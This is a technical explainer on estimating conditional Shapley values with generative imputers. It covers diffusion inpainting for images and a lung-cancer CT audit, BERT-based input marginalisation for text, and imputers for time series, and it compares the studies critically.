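A photograph scaled to 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, has 50,176 pixels. Hiding one hardly matters, because its neighbours almost determine its colour. Most explanations of image models therefore treat groups of pixels as the features. The simplest groups are square patches, and another common choice is *superpixels*, which are compact regions of similar colour. According to *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), superpixels reduce thousands of pixels to a few hundred regions. Computing exact Shapley values is practical only with far fewer regions, so *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025) divides each photograph into 14, which gives 16,384 coalitions.

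The way pixels are grouped into regions affects the credits. A dog that forms a single region is either wholly visible or wholly hidden, but if it covers three regions, three quarters of coalitions show only part of it. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) uses shapes found in the image as the features, so the explanation can also describe the size and geometry of the shapes that receive credit.

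The fill for a hidden region must be plausible at every scale. Colours must continue across the region's edge, textures must match, outlines must join up, and the whole image must show a possible scene. For example, grass filled in over a dog's legs may match the surrounding lawn perfectly but leave the dog's body with nothing supporting it.

### From grey squares to learned inpainting

The oldest approach, still in use, is to paint hidden regions grey or blur them. The 14-region study sets them to grey, and *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026), which also treats image explanation as a cooperative game, fills them with a fixed baseline. A grey patch creates edges that real photographs don't have. It also can't hide a region that is already the same grey, so that region gets no credit even if the classifier depends on it.

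In 2017, Zintgraf and co-authors replaced the grey patch with random draws. They assumed that the pixels in a small window follow a multivariate normal distribution, and drew values for the hidden patch given the surrounding pixels in the window. This is the Gaussian method from tabular data, applied locally. For a whole photograph with three colour values per pixel, the covariance matrix would have about 11 billion distinct entries. A local window keeps the matrix manageable, but the draws can't depend on anything outside it. A normal distribution also reproduces smooth variation better than sharp outlines. Zintgraf and co-authors hid one patch at a time, so they didn't need to fill in large sets of pixels.

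The next step was *inpainting*, in which a neural network is trained to fill holes in images. Chang and co-authors used such a network in 2019 to search for the smallest region that a classifier needs to recognise an object. In 2020, Agarwal and Nguyen added an inpainting network called DeepFill to existing explanation methods, including LIME, which hides random regions and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs. This early work is now mainly of historical interest, but the idea is still used with newer networks such as LaMa, which *Inpainting Insights* (2026) combines with LIME.

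These systems produce one fill for each mask. If half of the plausible completions contain a dog, v(S) for a perfect dog classifier should be 0.5, but a single fill gives either 0 or 1. Running the same network again gives the same fill. Estimating the average requires a generator that produces many different completions in proportion to their probability.

### How diffusion and flow matching work

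A *diffusion model* generates images by removing noise. In training, one takes a clean image x_0, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and has a network D estimate the clean image from the noisy one:

x_σ = x_0 + σε

minimise the average of ‖ D(x_σ, σ) − x_0 ‖²

The squared-error identity implies that the best estimate is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by how probable each is given the noisy image. For example, suppose an image has a single pixel whose value follows a standard normal distribution. If the noise has σ = 1 and the noisy value is 1.2, the best estimate is 0.6, because noise accounts for half the variance. The estimate is close to the original image when there is very little noise and blurry when there is a lot.

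To generate an image, one starts from pure noise with a large σ and lowers the noise level in small steps. A step from σ to a smaller σ′ is

x_σ′ = x_σ + (1 − σ′²/σ²) (D(x_σ, σ) − x_σ) + √(σ² − σ′²) ε

Each step moves the image part of the way towards the network's estimate and then adds a little fresh noise. Without the fresh noise, the images would drift towards averages and vary too little. The general layout appears while the noise is still strong, and fine detail appears near the end. Different random noise produces different images.

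*Flow matching* replaces the repeated noise with a smooth path. One pairs a random noise image ε with a real image x_0 and draws a straight line between them:

x_t = (1 − t)ε + t x_0, for t from 0 to 1

The velocity along this line is x_0 − ε. Many lines pass near any given point, and a network learns their average velocity there by least squares. To generate an image, one draws noise at t = 0 and follows the learned velocities to t = 1 in small steps, so all the randomness comes from the starting point. In *MotionBench-XAI*, Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane (2026) built a flow matching imputer for Shapley explanations of motion recordings, electrocardiograms and audio.

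### Making the model respect the known pixels

A diffusion model trained on whole images samples from p(x), but v_cond requires samples from p(x_rest | x_S). The easiest adaptation is *re-insertion*, which requires no new training. After each denoising step, the sampler overwrites the known pixels with their true values plus noise at the current level, then continues with the whole image.

The two-feature example shows why re-insertion is only approximate. The features have a correlation of 0.9 and we know that x2 = 2, so x1 should have a mean of 1.8 and a variance of 0.19. Suppose the diffusion model is perfect and the steps are very small. Re-insertion then gives x1 a mean of

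(2 / 0.9) × (1 − √0.19) = 1.25

and a variance of 0.31. We know x2 exactly, but the network receives a noisy copy. While the noise is strong, this copy has little influence on x1, and the later steps only partly make up for it. In a photograph, the hidden half may settle into a layout that doesn't fit the visible half.

RePaint, a well-known version from 2022, adds noise back and repeats the steps several times. With enough repetitions at every noise level, it would give the correct result in the example. But with images, moving from one plausible layout to another can take very many repetitions.

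The second approach is *guidance*, which adds a correction to each step. Dividing D(x_σ, σ) − x_σ by σ² gives the *score*, the direction in which the log density of noisy images rises fastest. The score needed for conditional sampling has two parts:

∇ log p(x_σ | x_S) = ∇ log p(x_σ) + ∇ log p(x_S | x_σ)

The diffusion model supplies the first part. The second part describes how to change the noisy image to make the known pixels more probable. Computing it exactly requires averaging over all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. A common shortcut is to use a single image instead, the network's estimate D.

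The shortcut can fail badly when the possible images differ a lot. Suppose a known pixel equals 1, and the clean images behind the current noisy one have 0 or 1 there with equal probability. The estimate D is then 0.5, which is not a possible value. If we assume a measurement error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the shortcut makes the correction 25 times too strong. One can tune the correction's strength by hand, but no single setting is right for every image and noise level.

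The third approach is to *train with masks*, as VAEAC does. Training adds noise only to the missing pixels and gives the network the mask and the clean known pixels. The network's best estimate is then an average over images that agree exactly with the known pixels, so the ordinary sampling steps produce samples from the correct conditional distribution. In the two-feature example, they give the correct mean and variance. As with VAEAC, the guarantee holds only in the ideal case. The approach also requires training a new model or adapting an existing one.

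### Limits on exact conditioning

*Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) proves that no algorithm, whether re-insertion, guidance or an improvement on them, can be both fast and accurate for every distribution, even if a diffusion model can generate complete images quickly. The proof assumes that *one-way functions* exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on the same assumption.

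In a simplified version, the left half of an image contains random bits and the right half contains the output of a one-way function applied to those bits. Generating a complete image is easy, because one can choose the bits and compute the function, but filling in the left half from the right is hard, because it requires inverting the function. The actual construction encodes the function's output in the fine spacing of the pixel values, which strong noise erases. A network of moderate size can therefore remove noise at every level, so the difficulty comes entirely from the conditioning.

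Training a network with masks doesn't avoid this problem, because a network that could quickly fill in the left half could also quickly reverse the function. Training therefore could not produce such a network for this distribution.

Generating complete images until one matches the known pixels does work, but the running time grows exponentially with the number of known values. Gupta and colleagues show that, under a stronger assumption about one-way functions, no general method can be much faster.

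*Particle methods* correct the bias of guidance by generating many candidate images, called particles, together. At each noise level, they weight the candidates by how well they fit the known pixels, then copy the good ones and discard the poor ones. This concentrates the computation on promising candidates, whereas weighting only the finished images would amount to the kernel method for tables and have the same shortage of close matches. The draws become exact as the number of particles goes to infinity, but the theorem implies that some distributions require a number that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the image. With a practical number of particles, many of the final images may come from copies of the same candidate, so 100 particles provide less information than 100 independent draws.

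These are worst-case results, like those for exact Shapley values. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, so the quality of a conditional image sampler has to be tested on the images in question. It doesn't imply that the hidden parts of images of lungs or dogs, which are not cryptographic codes, are hard to fill in.

### Explaining handwritten digits

Frye and colleagues explained a network that recognises handwritten digits with 98% accuracy, treating each of the 784 black-or-white pixels as a separate feature. They trained a generative model on these images, but the conditional explanations they show come from a surrogate regression, which doesn't fill in pixels. These explanations therefore illustrate what conditional Shapley values look like for images, but they aren't evidence of how well an imputer works.

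The experiment used 16,000 random samples per pixel, or about 12.5 million for each digit. The remaining random error averaged 0.2% of the largest value in each image. With marginal sampling, the credit was faint and spread over the area around the digit. With conditional sampling, it was more concentrated and clearly showed the strokes and some important empty areas. An empty area can matter as much as a stroke, since closing the gap at the top of a 4 turns it into a 9.

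The difference comes from how many pixels must be known before the network's output becomes informative. With splices, adding a pixel changed the average output mainly when the coalition was already very large, because smaller coalitions produced images that mixed two digits. Far fewer known pixels were enough to make the output informative when the hidden ones were filled with conditional values.

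A clearer picture is not necessarily a more accurate explanation, because conditional values spread credit across neighbouring pixels that carry the same information. This tends to produce smooth strokes whatever the network does. The error scores in the previous section are better evidence, and the surrogate does better on those too.

### An audit of a lung cancer model

In medical imaging, healthy tissue is often the natural choice for filling hidden pixels. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) cites earlier studies that used inpainting to remove tumours and other lesions from scans. *Auditing Sybil* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2026) combines this idea with Shapley values to examine Sybil, a neural network that predicts a person's lung cancer risk over six years from a single CT scan.

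The features were the *nodules*, small growths in the lung that may or may not be cancerous. For a scan with N nodules, the method works as follows:

1. Hide one nodule and use a diffusion model to fill the hole from the surrounding tissue. Do this once for each nodule.
2. Paste all the fills into the scan, which gives a version without nodules.
3. Put the original nodules back in every possible combination, and run Sybil on each of the 2^N scans.
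4. Calculate a credit for each nodule and an interaction for each pair.

The diffusion model was trained on 64 × 64 × 64 cubes cut from the scans of a large American screening trial, with random blobs masking up to 40% of each cube. Training required no nodule labels. Nodules rarely take up more than 0.1% of the lung, so the model nearly always fills a masked region with healthy tissue.

Sobieski and colleagues' algorithm draws each fill conditionally on the rest of the scan, although they call the audit interventional and give the marginal sampling formula for v(S). Marginal sampling would paste in tissue from other patients regardless of the surroundings. The algorithm doesn't fully estimate v_cond, because it uses one draw instead of an average and keeps the same fill for every coalition. Each fill also comes from a scan in which the other nodules are still present.

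The audit's value function is best described as a patient-specific baseline. The credits and interactions add up to the difference between Sybil's output for the real scan and its output for the same scan without nodules, not the difference from the average patient. For an audit, this is arguably more useful than v_cond, because a doctor might want to know how much of this patient's risk comes from the nodules.

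The fills looked realistic. Two radiologists examined 40 cubes, half of them real healthy tissue and half with a nodule removed, and told them apart with 57% accuracy. This is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, but the test was small. Even if each radiologist judged all 40 cubes, their true accuracy could be about two thirds.

Sobieski and colleagues also measured how closely the fills matched the original content of 3,226 masked cubes. The typical error was 125 Hounsfield units, the units of density in CT scans, compared with 279 and 440 for two existing generators adapted with RePaint. Training with masks may explain the smaller error, but the generators also differed in other aspects of their training and in input size. The two existing generators scored slightly better on a measure of structural similarity, with 0.68 and 0.66 compared with 0.60.

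A network can respond to flaws in the filled-in regions that a radiologist doesn't notice. To check for this, Sobieski and colleagues replaced random parts of the lung that contained no nodules and that Sybil's attention mechanism had not highlighted. Sybil's output hardly changed, so the filling process alone doesn't seem to explain the results.

The comparison with simpler fills is less convincing, because it sets repeated runs of one method against four different methods. The credits varied very little across five runs of the diffusion model, and far more across four simple fills, such as the average density or a fixed lung density. But any one of those simple fills would give identical credits in every run.

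They applied the audit to LUNA25, a set of 4,069 scans from the same screening trial, and to 243 scans of more severe cases from their own collection. In most scans, the nodules' individual credits almost perfectly reproduced Sybil's outputs for all combinations of nodules. Adding pairwise interactions accounted for nearly all the rest.

Individual cases showed both sensible and faulty behaviour. In one false alarm, nodules accounted for 60% of the predicted risk, mostly because of a large, dense one that would worry a radiologist. In a patient with cancer whose risk Sybil badly underestimated, nodules accounted for only 11%. Sobieski and colleagues then applied the same method to regions that Sybil's attention mechanism highlighted. In one patient without cancer, half the predicted risk came from two ECG electrodes attached to the chest.

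They also ran the generator in the other direction, inserting nodules at about 200,000 positions. Sybil responded less to malignant nodules near the outer edge of the lung, where the most common type of lung cancer usually develops. Distance from the edge explained only 7% of the variation in response, but 46% when its effect could differ between nodules. These insertion scores are differences between two outputs, not Shapley values.

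### When the fill restores the object

If the visible part of a photograph shows a dog's body, a good conditional sampler will usually fill in a dog's head. Suppose a classifier gives the full photograph a 0.9 probability of "dog", its average prediction is close to 0, and the sampler can restore either part from the other. The head and the body then each get a credit of about 0.45. These are the correct conditional Shapley values, because both parts reveal the same information.

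It is the wrong answer for someone who wants to know what the classifier would do if the object were absent. In the Sybil audit, a restored nodule would leave the predicted risk unchanged and get no credit, which would make it look as if the nodule had no effect on Sybil's prediction.

This may have affected one of the audit's findings. Many confirmed cancers in LUNA25 had a nodule contribution near zero, and Sobieski and colleagues conclude that Sybil frequently ignores known lesions. But their masks for LUNA25 were spheres around each nodule's recorded position. In their own collection, where radiologists had drawn the outlines, nodules contributed more. They attribute the difference to the more severe cases in that collection. Spheres that left part of a tumour visible could also explain it, since Sybil could respond to the visible part or the generator could extend it into the masked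 area.

One remedy is to also hide a margin around the object, which *Inpainting Insights* includes as a setting. The margin removes leftover edges and shadows, but also some of the real background. It doesn't help when the wider scene suggests the object, for example when an empty saddle on a horse suggests a rider.

Large holes cause a different problem with generators that follow a text prompt. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to replace parts of a photograph so that the classifier's second choice becomes more likely. When the hole covers more than half the image, the generator often just adds another object. The study therefore replaces at most 50% of the image, but about half the weight in a Shapley calculation falls on coalitions that hide more. A prompt also adds information that isn't in the known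 pixels, so the fills are not draws from p(x_rest | x_S).

### When the generator learned from different images

The conditional distribution in v_cond is that of the population for which one wants explanations. A general image generator was trained on other pictures, so it may fill holes with things that are rare or absent in that population, or be unable to produce things that are common there. The Stable Diffusion study tests only certain classes because the generator can't reproduce some categories, especially closely related ones, in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. If it can't generate a particular breed of dog, hiding part of such a dog will lower the classifier's output for that breed too much, and the hidden part will get too much credit.

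The Sybil audit largely avoids this because Sybil's developers and the auditors trained their models on scans from the same trial. The more severe cases in the auditors' own collection are less like the scans used to train both models. The generator also had trouble with unusually large nodules, which the auditors think training on larger cubes would fix.

A generator that rarely produces unusual objects can still be useful. The audit found the ECG electrodes because the diffusion model replaced them with what would normally be there. To estimate v_cond, however, the generator should produce electrodes as often as they occur in similar patients.

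Computing MSE_v on held-out images from the right population can help detect a mismatch. If a generator trained on local images scores clearly better than a general one, the general one is estimating the wrong averages. The test is a weak check for rare objects, because they hardly affect the overall score.

### The cost of one explanation

For a table, running the explained model takes most of the time. With a diffusion imputer, producing the fills usually does, because every fill needs many runs of a large network. The number of generator runs is

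coalitions × K × denoising steps

The table below assumes 100 denoising steps, as in the Sybil audit, and 10 milliseconds per run, a figure chosen for illustration.

| Method | Fills | Generator runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 regions, all coalitions, K = 10 | 163,830 | 16.4 million | 46 hours |
| 14 regions, 1,000 sampled coalitions, K = 10 | 10,000 | 1 million | 2.8 hours |
| 14 regions, 100 random orders, K = 1 | 1,400 | 140,000 | 23 minutes |
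| 5 nodules, one fill each | 5 | 500 | 5 seconds |

The third row uses Štrumbelj and Kononenko's random-order method, which needs only one fill per coalition. If the change in output when a region appears has a standard deviation of 0.2, the region's credit averaged over 100 orders has a standard error of 0.02.

The last row shows how many generator runs the Sybil audit saves by reusing its fills. For a scan with five nodules, making ten new fills for each of the 31 coalitions with at least one hidden nodule would take 31,000 runs instead of 500. The audit also runs Sybil 32 times.

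Training the audit's generator, which has 76 million parameters, also took about 1,600 hours on A100 graphics cards, although the trained generator can be used for any number of scans and for other lung models. Surrogate regression avoids the denoising steps, but it doesn't produce a filled-in scan for a radiologist to inspect.

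## Text and time series: filling in words and time steps

A text classifier takes a sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) as input, and a Shapley explanation of its output usually treats each word as a feature. The simplest ways to hide a word are to delete it or replace it with a special symbol, but either can change the prediction for reasons unrelated to the word.

### What a gap does to the classifier

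*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier rates as positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding symbol lowers the probability to 0.890, which would give the comma a credit of 2.5 on the paper's log-odds scale (base 2). But replacing the comma with "a" lowers the probability only to 0.977, so the comma hardly matters. The classifier is reacting to the padding symbol, which normally appears only after the end of a short text.

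A mask symbol has the same problem. It appears in a language model's original training, but not in the later training of a classifier built on that model, so the later training doesn't determine the classifier's output for a sentence with masks.

Deleting a word often leaves a broken sentence, such as "The plot was". Sometimes it leaves a grammatical sentence with a different meaning, as when "The plot was not dull" becomes "The plot was dull".

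Recent work still fills in missing features with simple replacements. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) illustrates its method with a toy example that replaces the missing words of "I like apples" with mask symbols. *Shapley in Context* (2026) uses a fixed baseline to explain language models' predictions on financial text. In *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (2026), a language model estimates probabilities such as a person's risk of a stroke, and the missing factors take their values from one reference person. The credit for an age of 79 might then come from comparing it with an age of 40.

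*llmSHAP* (2025) gives a large language model only part of the prompt. This is convenient because the model will respond to almost any fragment, but its response may not match the average of its responses to the full prompts that could contain that fragment. Responses also vary from run to run, and *llmSHAP* points out that this can break some of the Shapley axioms. For example, a phrase that makes no difference may get credit only because the two responses being compared came from different random draws.

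### Input marginalisation

Kim and colleagues fill the gap with BERT, a *masked language model*. BERT learned to guess hidden words from the words on both sides of them, and for each gap it outputs a probability for every one of the 30,522 tokens in its vocabulary. Their method, *input marginalisation*, has four steps:

1. Replace one word with the mask symbol and give the sentence to BERT.
2. Put each candidate word in the gap and run the explained model on the completed sentence.
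3. Average the model's outputs, weighted by BERT's probabilities.
4. Subtract the log odds of this average from the log odds of the original prediction.

The mask symbol goes only to BERT, and the explained model always receives a complete sentence. Step 3 computes

v(S) = Σ over words w of p(w | the other words) × f(sentence with w in the gap)

This is v_cond for the coalition that lacks only one word. Listing all the candidates removes the need for random draws. Skipping those with a probability below 1 in 100,000 left an average of 791 candidates per gap, and the resulting credits correlated at 0.9999 with those from the full calculation.

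On film reviews, the average credit of neutral words fell from 0.175 when missing words were replaced with padding to 0.053 when BERT filled them in. The words filled in also have to suit the kind of text. Words like "film" and "movie" got high credit at first because BERT, trained on general text, gave them too low a probability for film reviews. After BERT was trained further on the reviews, the credit of "film" in one example fell from 0.256 to 0.007.

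### Hiding "dull" in a film review

Suppose a classifier gives the probability that a review is positive. We hide the last word of two reviews, "The plot was dull" and "I walked out because the plot was dull". The table lists four plausible fills with made-up probabilities and scores:

| Fill | Probability, first review | Score, first review | Probability, second review | Score, second review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
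| gripping | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| clever | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| confusing | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| dull | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.02 |

For the first review,

v(S) = 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.55

Revealing "dull" lowers the prediction from 0.55 to 0.08, a change of −0.47. For the second review, the same sum gives 0.04, and revealing "dull" lowers it only to 0.02 because the opening words already imply a bad review.

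Input marginalisation would stop there and give "dull" almost no credit in the second review. A Shapley value also counts the coalitions in which the opening is missing. Treat "I walked out because" as one feature and "dull" as another, with "the plot was" always known. Suppose v is 0.55 when both are missing and 0.08 when only "dull" is known. Then

φ_dull = ½ (0.08 − 0.55) + ½ (0.02 − 0.04) = −0.245

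φ_opening = ½ (0.04 − 0.55) + ½ (0.02 − 0.08) = −0.285

The two features share the credit almost equally. In a longer review with ten equally clear signs of the reviewer's opinion, each would get about a tenth of the credit.

### A dispute over predictable words

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, object that input marginalisation gives almost no credit to any word BERT can guess, regardless of how the classifier uses it. In the phrase "hot air balloons", each word is nearly certain given the other two. BERT puts the original word back, so the prediction doesn't change and all three words get a credit near zero. Such words still got almost no credit when Pham and colleagues randomised weights in the classifier. BERT guessed the hidden word correctly 49% to 65% of the time on their three data sets, so the problem is common.

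Hiding one word at a time has a serious flaw, which also appeared in the 1 OR 1 example in the first section. Shapley values avoid it. If any one of the three words is enough to reveal the phrase, the first one added gets the credit. Each word comes first in a third of the orderings, so each gets a third of the credit.

Pham and colleagues also found that the test in Kim and colleagues' paper favoured that paper's own method, input marginalisation. The test replaces the highest-ranked words with BERT's guesses and measures how fast the prediction falls. Input marginalisation came first on that test, but it came last, behind three simpler methods, when the test deleted the words instead. A fairer test removes the highest-ranked words from all the data and retrains the classifier, so a larger fall in accuracy means a better ranking. Input marginalisation did slightly worse than simple deletion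 when 10% of the words were removed, with accuracy falling to 76.2% rather than 74.6%. This was the only statistically significant difference between the two methods in the retraining tests.

One reason is that deleting a single word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 1 to 5 percentage points, whereas deleting about half the words lowered it by 16 to 26. When Pham and colleagues used BERT to fill many gaps at once in LIME, the explanations did slightly but consistently better on the retraining tests. That result is more relevant to Shapley values, whose coalitions also hide half the words on average. It is still only indirect evidence, because they used BERT's single best guess for each gap instead of averaging over many draws. The explanations also agreed slightly less well with the words people had highlighted.

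### Filling several gaps at once

Given a sentence with two gaps, BERT outputs a separate distribution for each gap. Drawing from them separately can produce combinations that nobody would write. Suppose that, of the reviews matching "a ___, ___ film", half say "bright, funny" and half say "dull, slow". BERT then gives "bright" and "dull" equal probability in the first gap, and "funny" and "slow" equal probability in the second. Half of the pairs drawn this way will be "bright, slow" or "dull, funny".

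If the classifier gives 0.95 to the positive pair, 0.05 to the negative pair and 0.2 to either mixed pair, the correct v(S) is 0.5, but separate draws give 0.35. More draws don't fix this error, because they come from the wrong distribution.

Kim and colleagues address this problem by filling one gap at a time, as the Universal Marginalizer does. If the first word drawn is "slow", BERT runs again with that word in place, which makes "dull" the likely choice for the other gap. This takes one run of BERT per missing word. With 100 random orders and one fill per coalition, a 20-word review needs 21,000 runs, or under two minutes assuming 5 milliseconds per run. A 143-word newsgroup post needs about a million runs, or 86 minutes.

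BERT is also less reliable when most of the text is missing, and Shapley coalitions often leave only a few scattered words. BERT's training hides only about 15% of the tokens, and Kim and colleagues stopped their test after replacing 20% of each sentence because they expected the fills to get worse. The number of mask symbols also fixes the length of the fill, so a one-token gap can't become "far too long".

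### What different language models can condition on

Most large language models generate text from left to right, using the earlier tokens to give the probability of the next one. They can easily complete a review from its opening, but when filling a gap they can't directly take account of the words after it.

Suppose the review is "The plot was ___, so I walked out". A left-to-right model fills the gap using only "The plot was", so with the probabilities in the table it draws "gripping" or "clever" 55% of the time. The correct probabilities also depend on how well the ending fits each fill:

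p(w | left, right) ∝ p(w | left) × p(right | left, w)

If "so I walked out" follows "gripping" or "clever" 0.1% of the time, "confusing" 2% of the time and "dull" 3% of the time, the two positive words should have a combined probability of about 5%.

When one word is missing, the model can score the ending once for each candidate word, but ten missing words have far too many combinations to score this way. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a similar obstacle in text generation, where generating token by token from scores for complete responses requires summing over all possible continuations at every step.

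*Masked diffusion language models* don't have this restriction. They train on texts with anything from a few tokens to all of them hidden, so their training resembles VAEAC's and covers the small coalitions that BERT's training mostly leaves out. To condition on any set of words, one keeps those words and masks the rest, and the model fills in the masks over several steps. But it usually fills several tokens per step and draws them separately, which brings back the "bright, slow" problem. Filling one token per step avoids this but takes more runs.

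Another option is to give an ordinary large language model the whole review with the gap marked and ask it to fill the gap. The model can then use the words on both sides, but its answers may not occur as often as the same words would in real reviews. Lowering the *temperature*, a setting that concentrates the draws on the most likely tokens, also changes v(S).

Language models can fill gaps in tables too. *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (2025) calls this promising and describes IPM, a 2021 method by Mei and co-authors for filling in missing categories. IPM uses a pre-trained language model to turn the rest of the row into a vector, then trains a classifier to predict the missing category from that vector. The classifier outputs probabilities, so one could sample from them to estimate v_cond. But IPM is trained on rows with one value removed at a time,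 while a coalition may lack most of the row.

### Random and conditional fills compared

Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, compared Shapley values based on random fills from other texts with values based on fills from a language model. In one test, Lu replaced the 20% of words with the highest credits and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. A larger fall counts as a better explanation. These are the results for a BERT classifier, with Lu's proposed correction in the last two columns:

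| Data | Random | Conditional | Random, corrected | Conditional, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Voice commands | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Neither kind of fill was consistently better. The test is also a poor way to choose between them, because Lu replaced the top words with padding or deleted them. Pham and colleagues found that such tests favour explanations that fill gaps in a similar way, and random fills, like padding and deletion, produce broken sentences. Conditional values instead measure how much each word reveals about the prediction.

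Lu's correction addresses fills that carry strong sentiment of their own. In Lu's example, the classifier correctly rates "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. When "is fun but" is known, one conditional fill is "practice is fun but brief", with a negative probability of 0.51. Restoring "plot" gives "plot is fun but brief" and lowers that probability to 0.03. "Plot" therefore seems to make the review more positive, although Lu's reference ranking puts it second among the words that make the review negative.

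To reduce the influence of such fills, Lu multiplies the prediction without the word by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is the entropy of the classifier's output for the substitute word alone, divided by the maximum possible entropy. It is 1 when the classifier gives every class the same probability and close to 0 when it is nearly certain of one class.

The correction improved every score in the table, but the results are no longer Shapley values. Lu's algorithm reduces only the prediction without the word and leaves the prediction with it unchanged. If both predictions are 0.9 and the weight is 0.8, the word gets a credit of 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.18, even though it makes no difference and should get zero. The credits also no longer add up to the prediction minus the average. The extra credit is largest when the substitutes carry strong sentiment, which mostly happens when the original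 word is an adjective or something similar. That may be why the corrected rankings do well on a test that rewards finding such words.

Lu also improved the sampler by training BERT further on the texts being explained, and the conditional explanations improved substantially. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' result for "film". The fills were still far from perfect. When the first four words of "most new movies have a bright sheen" were known, one fill was "most new movies have gone the back". The three new words don't fit together, which often happens when a model fills each gap separately.

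### Conditioning on the past or on both sides

Like left-to-right language models, forecasting models predict each step from earlier ones. This makes them an obvious choice for filling a gap in a time series, but they ignore any known values that come later.

Suppose a standardised heart rate has a correlation of 0.9 between one minute and the next, and each minute depends on the earlier ones only through the minute before it. The first minute is 2, the third is 0 and the second is missing. Conditioning on the past alone gives the second minute a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.44. Conditioning on both sides gives

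mean = 0.9 × (2 + 0) / (1 + 0.81) = 0.99

and a standard deviation of 0.32. A typical fill from the forecasting model would be about 1.8, which makes the known value of 0 a minute later a drop of 3.7 standard deviations below what one would expect. The completed series then contains a jump that real heart rates rarely make, and the explained model may respond to it.

Conditioning on the past is correct when the coalition contains nothing later than the gap. Asymmetric Shapley values ensure this if one treats time as the causal order, because the steps can then arrive only from first to last. The credit of step t is

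φ_t = v(first t steps) − v(first t − 1 steps)

The attribution for step t is how much the expected prediction changes when that step arrives. A series of 100 steps needs only 101 coalitions, and an accurate forecasting model can generate all the samples. The same method works for text with a left-to-right language model. The drawback is that when two steps carry the same information, the earlier one gets all the credit.

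### Testing imputers on movement, heartbeats and sound

Papillon and colleagues compared imputers on five artificial sets of movement recordings and three real data sets. The real data were electrocardiograms, five-second sound clips, and recordings of people walking, which were used to predict the severity of Parkinson's disease. They treated three kinds of feature as players: stretches of time, parts of the recording such as a body joint, and combinations of the two.

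Their value function differs from v_cond because they averaged several fills into one and ran the explained model once on the result, instead of running it on every fill and averaging the outputs. The difference matters for nonlinear models. In the earlier example where x1 must be −2 or 2 and the model returns x1², the average fill is 0, so the output is 0, although v_cond is 4. Averaging several possible movements may also produce a movement nobody can make.

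They knew the exact conditional averages for the artificial data, so they could calculate the correct credits under their definition. The table gives the error for stretches of time, measured as one minus the correlation with the correct conditional credits:

| Imputer | 5 joints, normal data | 17 joints, normal data | 5 joints, heavy-tailed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
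| Marginal sampling | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Kernel weights | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Gaussian | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| VAEAC | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Flow matching | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Exact conditional draws | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

VAEAC did better than draws from the true conditional distribution. This is possible because each sampling method averaged just five draws, so much of the error in the table comes from random noise rather than the quality of the distribution. VAEAC can beat the exact sampler if its draws have nearly the right mean but vary too little. Too little variation helps here, but it would be a fault when estimating v_cond for a nonlinear model. Noise also explains much of the error of marginal sampling. Every feature in these data has an average of zero, so filling with zeros gives the same result as averaging infinitely many marginal draws, and zero filling did about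 as well as the Gaussian method.

Papillon and colleagues conclude that the choice of players matters more than the choice of imputer. Their clearest example is an artificial walking pattern that repeats over time. VAEAC's error was 0.87 when the players were stretches of time and 0.22 when they were joints. Each stretch contains nearly the same information, so the correct credits are almost equal and small errors can change their order. But exact conditional draws had an error of 0.22 when the players were stretches of time, so a better imputer would have helped as much as changing the players.

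They also checked whether the learned imputers could reconstruct hidden parts of the real recordings. A 12-lead electrocardiogram records the same heartbeat from 12 angles. When they hid one lead, the average fill had a correlation of 0.95 or 0.96 with the true signal. When they hid a stretch of time in all the leads, the correlation was 0.05 for VAEAC and 0.10 for flow matching. This may overstate the failure, because realistic heartbeats at slightly wrong times would also correlate poorly with the true signal. For the walking data, both imputers scored at least 0.96, but so did copying another part of the same recording, so the high scores are little evidence that the imputers condition on the visible data.

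The correct credits for real data are unknown, so their accuracy is judged indirectly, and the two usual measures disagreed. One correlates the credits of the hidden players with the fall in the prediction, and the other removes players in order of credit and measures the average fall. For stretches of time in the electrocardiograms, marginal sampling did best on the first measure, scoring 0.91 to VAEAC's 0.85. VAEAC scored 0.59 on the second measure and marginal sampling scored 0.18, even though VAEAC could barely reconstruct those stretches. Papillon and colleagues calculated both measures using each method's own fills, so a high score may reflect how strongly the explained model reacts to the fills rather than how accurate the credits are.
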